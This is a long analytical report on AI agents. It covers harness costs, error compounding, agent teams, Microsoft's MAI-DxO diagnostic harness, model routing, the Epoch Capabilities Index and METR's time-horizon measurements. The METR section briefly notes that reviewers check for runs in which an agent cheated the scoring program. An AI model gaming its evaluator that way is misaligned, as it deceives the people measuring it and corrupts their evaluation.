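Tools can raise a model's score considerably, as they did for Qwen3.8 Flash on laboratory questions. But the cost of using them grows faster than the number of calls, because the harness resends the whole history with every call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model receives 1,000 tokens on the first call and 100,000 on the hundredth, for a total of about 5 million. Providers usually charge less for repeated text, but long jobs are still expensive.

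The harness can manage the agent's memory by summarising the history or saving notes to a file. Either method makes later calls cheaper, but the agent may lose a detail it needs.

A harness can check work by running a program's tests or by asking another copy of the model to review an answer. Tests cost little to run and are fairly dependable, but much work outside programming has no equivalent, and a reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model it reviews. Making four attempts at a task costs four times as much as making one, and helps only if the harness can identify which attempt succeeded.

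Higher reasoning effort costs more, but it lowered accuracy in the majority of runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025). The study tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and also varied the harness. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use the extra reasoning better.

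### Small errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Now suppose the harness checks every step and lets the model retry once when the check finds an error. If the check catches 90% of errors, the chance that a step ends up right is

0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.99891

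and the chance of completing all 100 steps is 0.99891¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The result depends heavily on the quality of the check:

| Errors caught at each step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| All | 99% |

The retries add very little overhead, because the agent makes only about one mistake per 100 steps. The checks add more, because the harness has to run 100 of them over the same 100 steps.

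A harness could instead test only the finished result and restart the whole task after a failure. With a perfect final test and up to three attempts, it would succeed about 75% of the time and use 204 steps on average. Applying the 90% check to each step is more reliable, and it also takes less work overall as long as a check takes no more work than a step.

All these figures assume that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step does not make a mistake at another more likely, and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. But real errors often share a cause. For example, a model that has misread an instruction will probably misread it again. If half of all errors recur on every retry, the harness with the 90% check completes only about 57% of tasks.

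Shared causes can also make the simple calculation too pessimistic. Suppose every error falls in the hardest tenth of tasks, where each step fails 10% of the time. Average reliability is still 99% per step, but the agent completes all the other tasks, so its overall success rate is at least 90% even without checking. The average reliability of a step therefore isn't enough to work out how often an agent will finish the job.

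### Teams of agents help when the work can be split

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. Researchers at Google and MIT tested 260 configurations, using six benchmarks, five ways of organising agents and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and prompts the same and gave each team the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

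In the simplest kind of team, the agents worked independently and the harness joined their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, divided up the work and reviewed the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

The table compares the average scores of the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent's. The changes are relative, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as +20%.

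| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% and a centralised team scored 63.1%. The single agent went through news and company filings one after another and examined none of them in depth, while a team could study several sources at once.

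The Minecraft tasks had to be done in order, and a single agent scored 56.8% on them, compared with 34.6% for the best kind of team. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent was doing necessary work, because the lookup took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents' messages to each other also used up steps that the team needed for the task.

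The results for software and command-line work are less certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. The budgets were also equal, so a company willing to pay for more steps might lose less by using a team. But coordination adds overhead, which by the study's measure ranged from 58% for independent agents to 515% for hybrid teams, relative to a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often the agents failed. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On both measures, teams that checked their work did better than teams that did not.

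Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks, but there were exceptions. On office tasks, a decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent, which already scored 62.9%. If the pattern holds, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, though people will also give better models harder tasks. The strongest models in the study included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best, so the threshold may have moved. The difference between parallel and sequential work seems more likely to last, because it comes from the tasks themselves.

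A later study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), reports that when agents built web applications together, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams, the tokens used for coordination outweighed the savings, and both total tokens and tokens per agent rose. This result measures only token use, so eight agents may not produce the best application.

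### Microsoft's medical harness helped some models much more than others

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), is a harness in which a single language model plays five doctors diagnosing a patient. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth opposes expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the group's work for mistakes. After a debate, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

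The researchers tested it on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient and has to request everything else. Another model has the full case file and provides a finding only when the system requests it. If the system orders a test that the doctors never ran, this model generates a plausible result.

Microsoft published its latest MAI-DxO results in *Science* in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 hard cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, who could consult reference materials. The study did not include specialists or whole teams, who would normally handle cases this difficult.

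The model accounts for most of that lead. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* gives the scores with and without the harness for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* gives them for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Basic prompt | With MAI-DxO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% | about 23 points |
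| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87% | about 15 points |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | about 4 points |

GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 43 points higher than the physicians, and the MAI-DxO harness added only about four more. As Inc. Russia points out, the gap between the weak and strong models was larger than the gain from the harness, and Gemini with the harness still did worse than GPT-5 without it.

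The ranking of the two OpenAI models reversed, however. GPT-5 scored seven points higher than GPT-5.5 with the basic prompt but about four points lower inside the harness. A hospital that compared the models on their own, then put the winner into MAI-DxO, would have chosen the model that performed worse there.

Microsoft was trying to lower costs as well as improve accuracy. With GPT-5 alone, each case cost an estimated $8,400, and the harness cut this by about $3,000. Nori and colleagues make clear that these costs are for simulated medical tests and visits to the doctor, though some news reports took them for the cost of running the AI. In their earlier experiments, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% at $7,850 per case without the harness. With it, o3 could reach about the same accuracy for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184.

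The harness made little difference on 325 emergency-department cases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, at a similar cost. Microsoft attributes this to gains shrinking as a model approaches the highest possible score.

It is also unclear how much of the gain on hard cases comes from the panel of doctors. In the 2025 experiments, the models without the harness received a minimal prompt with instructions for ordering tests and asking questions but no advice on diagnosis. A single agent with more careful instructions might have closed some of the gap.

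### Changing the model can mean rebuilding the software around it

Businesses often assume they can replace an agent's model whenever a better one appears. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of them said their company had replaced the model in a working product during the past year while keeping the rest of the application.

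Of that group, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond switching the model, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. In 45% of cases, the company had to rework the application after performance fell, or went back to the old model. The survey did not cover what the engineers had to change, but prompts, tools and tests that suit one model may not suit another.

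Ren Zhang, who leads PayPal's AI products, says the company decided to do less fine-tuning partly because it would have to repeat the training for every new model.

Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that a company will probably see "the most severely different results based on the harness", and that the choice among leading models matters less. The medical results are consistent with this. With GPT-5.5, the harness mattered about twice as much as the choice between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5 made a very large difference, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was never a leading model.

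### Cheaper models can do the routine steps

An agent does not have to use the same model throughout. In model routing, software chooses a model for each call. Shivam, in *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model*, gives the example of an agent that fixes a bug. A strong model studies the code and makes a plan, then a smaller one edits the files. If the tests pass, the job is done. If they fail in a complicated way, the router brings the strong model back. (A router chooses only the model, while an orchestrator decides what happens next and which agent does it.)

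Nvidia says that in its own internal tests, its routing software, NeMo Switchyard, matched the accuracy of leading models at about a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The saving will vary with how often the small model succeeds.

Suppose a step costs $1 with a strong model and 20 cents with a cheap one, and the router tries the cheap model first. If the cheap model succeeds 70% of the time, the average cost is 50 cents, because every step costs 20 cents and 30% of steps cost another $1 for the strong model. If the cheap model succeeds only 10% of the time, the average is $1.10, more than using the strong model alone. These figures assume that the harness detects every failure. A missed error adds no cost at that step but may ruin the whole task.

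Sellers of routing software admit that choosing the right model is hard. Varun Talwar, a co-founder of the routing company Tetrate, told VentureBeat that the company's automatic mode was not yet "fully there" in matching models to tasks. His customers try it with one team first, and make it the default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen. They may need to test again after an update, since a model's price and abilities can change.

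### Agents are a way of using general models

Most of the agents described here are general models inside a harness, although the account that became popular in 2024 presented agents as the next step after scaling general models. MAI-DxO needs no medical training of its own and has worked with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. Kim and colleagues found that average scores rose with the general ability of the underlying model, both for single agents and for all four kinds of team. If general models stopped improving, agents would lose one of their main sources of progress.

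A good harness can still substitute for waiting for the next model. With the MAI-DxO harness, o3 reached 85.5% on the hard medical cases in 2025, while the newer GPT-5 scored 78.9% without it. Microsoft may have changed the test between the two studies, so the exact difference is uncertain, but o3 and GPT-5 scored almost the same without a harness.

Routing also lets a system use small specialised models alongside larger ones. The freelance marketplace Upwork uses small, tuned models for repetitive work, such as matching freelancers to jobs, and larger models for open-ended work.

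Companies can build valuable businesses on harnesses. Rogo, which sells an AI product to investment banks, runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Its chief executive, Gabe Stengel, who has a commercial interest in the claim, told Semafor that there is "so much to build outside of the core model intelligence". OpenAI and Anthropic now also compete with Rogo. According to Semafor's *The investment banking AI push is a rising tide* (2026), OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers to train its financial products, and in May 2026 Anthropic launched its own agents for reviewing balance sheets and drafting pitches. One banker who uses Rogo said that even a better product from OpenAI would have trouble replacing it, because his firm had already built Rogo into its employees' daily work.

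## Can one score for general ability predict performance on a particular task?

If AI abilities all rise together, a forecaster can use a single trend in general ability to roughly predict gains in tax advice, drug chemistry and software repair. If developers can raise one ability without raising the others, forecasters need separate tests and a separate trend for each task. OpenAI's newest general models provide evidence for both possibilities, since they improved across the life sciences but still lagged far behind specialised models at predicting protein shapes.

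The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models' general ability on one scale. Much of the evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from this index or versions of it, so its reliability matters beyond predicting performance on single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most of them work at Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind paid for the research.

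### How the index works

Early models score close to zero on a hard benchmark, and a few years later the best ones score close to 100%, so no single test can compare GPT-2 with GPT-5. Ho and colleagues linked the tests through models that had taken several of them. If the same models score 90% on one test and 20% on another, the gap gives an estimate of how much harder the other test is. The formula is

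expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point. It is steep when the questions are all about equally hard, and shallow when a test mixes easy and hard ones.

A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks. The fit determines only relative positions, because adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

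Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| Model's ability | Expected on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model's general ability score must rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to go from 20% to 80%, but by only 13 points for the same gain on ARC-AGI. Steady progress in general ability can therefore look gradual on one benchmark and sudden on another.

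### When a model beats its prediction

Suppose a model's results on a dozen other benchmarks put its ability at 140, and it then scores 72% on ARC-AGI. The formula predicts 25%, so the residual (the actual score minus the predicted one) is 47 percentage points. The formula predicts 72% for a model with an ability of 150, so on this test the model performs like one rated ten points higher. That is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out a little under 14 months apart. At that pace, a forecaster relying on the general score would have expected the result about seven months later than it came.

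The residual alone is not enough to identify its cause. The developer may have trained the model on puzzles, or the questions may have leaked into its training data. The testers may also have used a better harness or more inference compute. Testing the model on new puzzles would help distinguish real skill from memorised answers, because only real skill should carry over.

A model's actual score on a task can differ greatly from the score its general ability predicts. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* tabulates an older version of the index, in which three small models had abilities between 103 and 105. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Falcon-40B scored 25%, Yi-6B scored 33% and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 66%. The highest scorer was a coding model, so a specialised model may also be unusually good at tasks outside the speciality it is named for.

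Most predictions are more accurate than this. Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The exceptions followed a pattern by model family and type of task. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

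### Benchmarks mostly agree about which models are better

Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category. Some pairs had only five models in common, so individual correlations are uncertain.

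Principal component analysis can show whether one general ability is enough to describe models' benchmark scores. With two benchmarks, each model is a point on a graph, with its mathematics score along the bottom and its coding score up the side. If models that score well on one tend to score well on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud sloping upwards. The first principal component is the direction along the length of the cloud, and a model's position in that direction serves as its general score. The second component runs across the width, separating models that are relatively better at mathematics from those relatively better at coding. If both sets of scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.73, the first component accounts for (1 + 0.73)/2 of the variance, or about 87%. The same method works with dozens of benchmarks.

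Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounted for about half the variance in the data behind the index. All its weights were positive, so models that scored higher on it tended to do better on every benchmark. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant when compared with random data. Its weights were positive for agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative for understanding video and for very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

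For the analysis, Epoch also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, so the exact weights should be read with some caution. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that recent Claude models still did better at software engineering than expected from their general scores. The weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared, with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both within a point of their general scores.

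Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce similar correlations today, but in the contingent world an ability that no developer invested in would fall behind.

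Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding did not automatically make its models outstanding at mathematics. OpenAI's decision to include its specialised coding training in GPT-5.4 is also consistent with the contingent world. But neither case shows how much each ability would have improved without training aimed at it.

### Release dates and size explain some of the agreement

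Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. GPT-2 is worse than a current model at chemistry, law and French, but we can't infer from this whether training a current model in chemistry would improve its French.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested how much of the general component arises because newer models are better at everything. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted the part of each score predicted by the model's release date, the figure fell to 77%. Improvement over time therefore explained some of the agreement between benchmarks, but most of it remained.

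Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contained just four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance. In a larger sample of 156 models and ten benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance.

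He also argues that the correlations left between benchmarks after removing the first component suggest specialisation beneath the general ability, because they are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But when five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, removing it produces an average near −0.25 by arithmetic alone. The exceptions are more informative than the average, since hard mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did simple arithmetic problems and coding (0.53).

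Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between scores on different tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined open models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, but fell to 0.48 after he controlled for each model's number of weights. A score that partly reflects size can still be useful for prediction, but it gives much less reason to expect that training a model of fixed size in one field will help it in another.

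*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 open models to compare several ways of describing ability. One gave each model a single general ability, and another added a separate ability for each benchmark. The paper tested how well each description could tell right answers from wrong ones in data held back from the fit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. General ability alone scored 0.90, and adding the benchmark abilities raised this to 0.95.

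The link between size and general ability was also very stable across different kinds of model. The link between size and raw benchmark scores varied between settings by almost as much as the average effect, and gains on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on another. Many of these open models are modified copies of a few originals, so the results may not carry over to the leading commercial models.

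### Specialised models are mostly missing

A model can enter the index only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Specialised models often lack these scores. AlphaFold, for example, can't answer written questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may also receive a low score despite being very capable in its field.

The correlations therefore describe mainly general models, which developers try to improve at many things at once. We can't infer from them whether abilities would rise together in models built for one field. For instance, a general score would not have shown how far general models trailed a specialist on the protein benchmark PG-LLM.

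Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that its general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 of them to make a separate cyber index. Its mathematics and software indices use subsets of the general benchmarks. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. But Epoch scales these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

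Even within a field, a benchmark may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns points out that people want to know whether a model can do mathematics, not whether it does well on a particular set of questions. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can alter a model's score, and some benchmarks' answer keys contain errors. Combining many benchmarks reduces errors specific to each one, but not errors they share. If benchmarks in general favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, as Naam argues, a combined index will favour them too.

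### The scale has no natural unit

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) replies in *General capability* that the spacing comes from the formula. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes a rise in score from 27% to 50% worth one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores just as well and space the models differently. The data can show that one model is better than another, but not that its lead is twice as large as some other model's.

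Lewis admits that changing the curve would barely change the broad picture. His more serious objection is that researchers design benchmarks around the models of the day. From 2024 onward, they introduced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. By his calculation, these newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If the mix of tests shifted towards the new models' strengths, the index could have started rising faster in 2024 even if broader ability did not.

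He calls the evidence for this "far from conclusive". WeirdML's scores showed no acceleration, which is consistent with his explanation, but it is only one benchmark. Ho and colleagues also tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. These problems make the near-doubling of the rate of progress in 2024 less certain, but they cast much less doubt on the finding that models kept improving.

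### Four abilities fit better than one

One response is to give each model several scores. An August 2026 extension of the index, which included people as well as models, used four scores, named fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). Most people find abstract puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a single score can't rank people and models correctly on both.

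Each benchmark gives its own weight to each of the four abilities. The expected score is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − d)))

where g is the score from guessing (0.25 on a four-option exam), the a's are the benchmark's weights, the C's are the model's abilities and d sets the difficulty. Because the formula adds the weighted abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

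This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability did, and it produced a separate forecast for each ability. The best models had already passed every human group in scientific knowledge. In agentic work, they were reaching the level of skilled generalists in about summer 2026. They still trailed experts at abstract puzzles, but were on trend to catch up with experts in the relevant field around spring 2027.

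Those dates are uncertain because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs gave different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new release usually improves on the one before. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person at abstract puzzles. The legacy scores are even less certain, because nobody had given the latest models the tests that best define that ability.

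### Where a single index is useful for forecasting

The index is most useful for predicting a general model's score on a mainstream benchmark it has not been tested on, once other models' results have established that benchmark's difficulty and slope. It can also help forecast short-term trends in general ability. Ho and colleagues tested a forecast that extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year, a respectable result given that they chose the date because it was so unfavourable. The index also tracked METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks.

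Predictions about the hardest tasks are less reliable. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, researchers can't tell from the scores whether it is slightly or far beyond current models. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If so, forecasts based on it would predict success later than it will actually happen.

A single index also predicts performance poorly in narrow fields where developers have invested unusually heavily or hardly at all. Ho and colleagues suggest that when models' strengths differ a lot on a benchmark, extrapolating from that benchmark's own past scores may work better. A drug company could do the same by using its unpublished measurements to test each new model on the predictions the company needs.

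A single score for each model can't account for the effect of the harness, which reversed the ranking of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on Microsoft's hard medical cases.

The index also cannot show how much a gain in ability will matter outside the tests. To judge whether AI has become a major cybersecurity risk, for example, Lewis recommends more specific evidence, including actual incidents, insurance premiums and tests of hacking ability.

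## Do trends in computing power and task length forecast what agents can do?

Forecasters often predict what agents will be able to do by extending the trend in training compute or in the length of tasks that agents complete. Training compute predicted ability well while developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs. It now predicts ability less well because reinforcement learning, inference compute and better harnesses also add ability, and the pretraining scaling law covers none of them.

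### Comparing other improvements with extra pretraining

In their 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit for these improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training computation to get the same rise in performance.

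Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP completes 30% of a set of programming tasks, or 45% with a better harness. If a similar model without the better harness needs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 45%, the harness has a compute-equivalent gain of six. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so the better harness makes the 45% score possible about 13 months earlier. A forecaster who tracked only training runs would miss this improvement.

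Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than five, and some had more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the gain depends on the model and the task. Microsoft's medical harness, for example, helped Gemini 2.5 Flash far more than GPT-5. Gains also multiply only if the improvements fix different mistakes, so gains of six and four don't always combine to 24.

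Those estimates predate reasoning models, but OpenAI's later results suggest a minimum for the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, o1 improved on GPT-4o through reasoning training by more than GPT-4.5 did through extra pretraining. If o1 used much the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, its compute-equivalent gain was larger than the factor by which OpenAI had increased pretraining compute for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published that factor.

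### Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves

Khatri and colleagues proposed a scaling law for reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025):

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the share it solved before. A is the upper limit that this share approaches as training continues. M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

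Other teams use a simpler formula in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. The table compares the two formulas for an invented model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with M at 10,000 chip-hours and B at 1.

| Chip-hours | Curve with a ceiling | Same gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 40,000 | 52% | 53% |
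| 160,000 | 58% | 67% |
| 640,000 | 59% | 80% |

A team that stopped at 20,000 chip-hours could not tell which formula was right. The two formulas' predictions differ by only one point at 40,000 chip-hours, but by 21 points at 640,000.

The same difficulty arises in real training runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both formulas fit the data almost perfectly, and that the ceiling usually appears only long after most teams have to stop training. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the computation in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do.

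Khatri and colleagues had more success with a training recipe they designed to be predictable. Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely matched its final results. They also found that a method that looks better with little computing power can be worse with a lot, so a curve measured for one recipe may not apply to another. A developer can use such curves to decide whether to continue a run. Outsiders rarely know a company's recipe or how much computing power it uses, so they need a measure based on what the finished agents can do.

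### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the best-known measure of this kind. METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

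METR then puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and k equal to 1, an agent has a 94% chance on a one-hour task, 80% on a four-hour task, 50% on a 16-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task.

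These percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A batch of short tasks also does not count as one long task, so an agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems has only shown that it can do one-hour tasks.

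### From seven months towards four

In its first results, published in March 2025, METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised the test, increasing the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR reports doubling times for both versions.

| Models released | Original test | Revised test |
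|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time chosen. In a year, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 53 hours if it doubled every seven months, 128 hours if it doubled every four months, and about 275 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, if it doubled every 89 days.

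Some of the faster growth in task length on METR's revised test comes from the new mix of tasks. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

The early part of the recent trend may also overstate progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models made much of that easier increase between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024.

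Growth stayed fast after that. METR first measured o3 in April 2025, and on the revised test its horizon was about two hours. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. That is at least three doublings in just under 13 months, or about one every four months.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that METR's estimate of the doubling time was more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that would move the forecast date for a given horizon by about five months. He could not check whether METR had given harder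 tasks to stronger people, which could have changed the doubling time as well.

### The test has too few long tasks

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks, which matter most, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

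METR's estimates were already very uncertain before Mythos. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, twice its estimate for the previous leader, but with an interval from five to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. When METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

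METR published a broader set of tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

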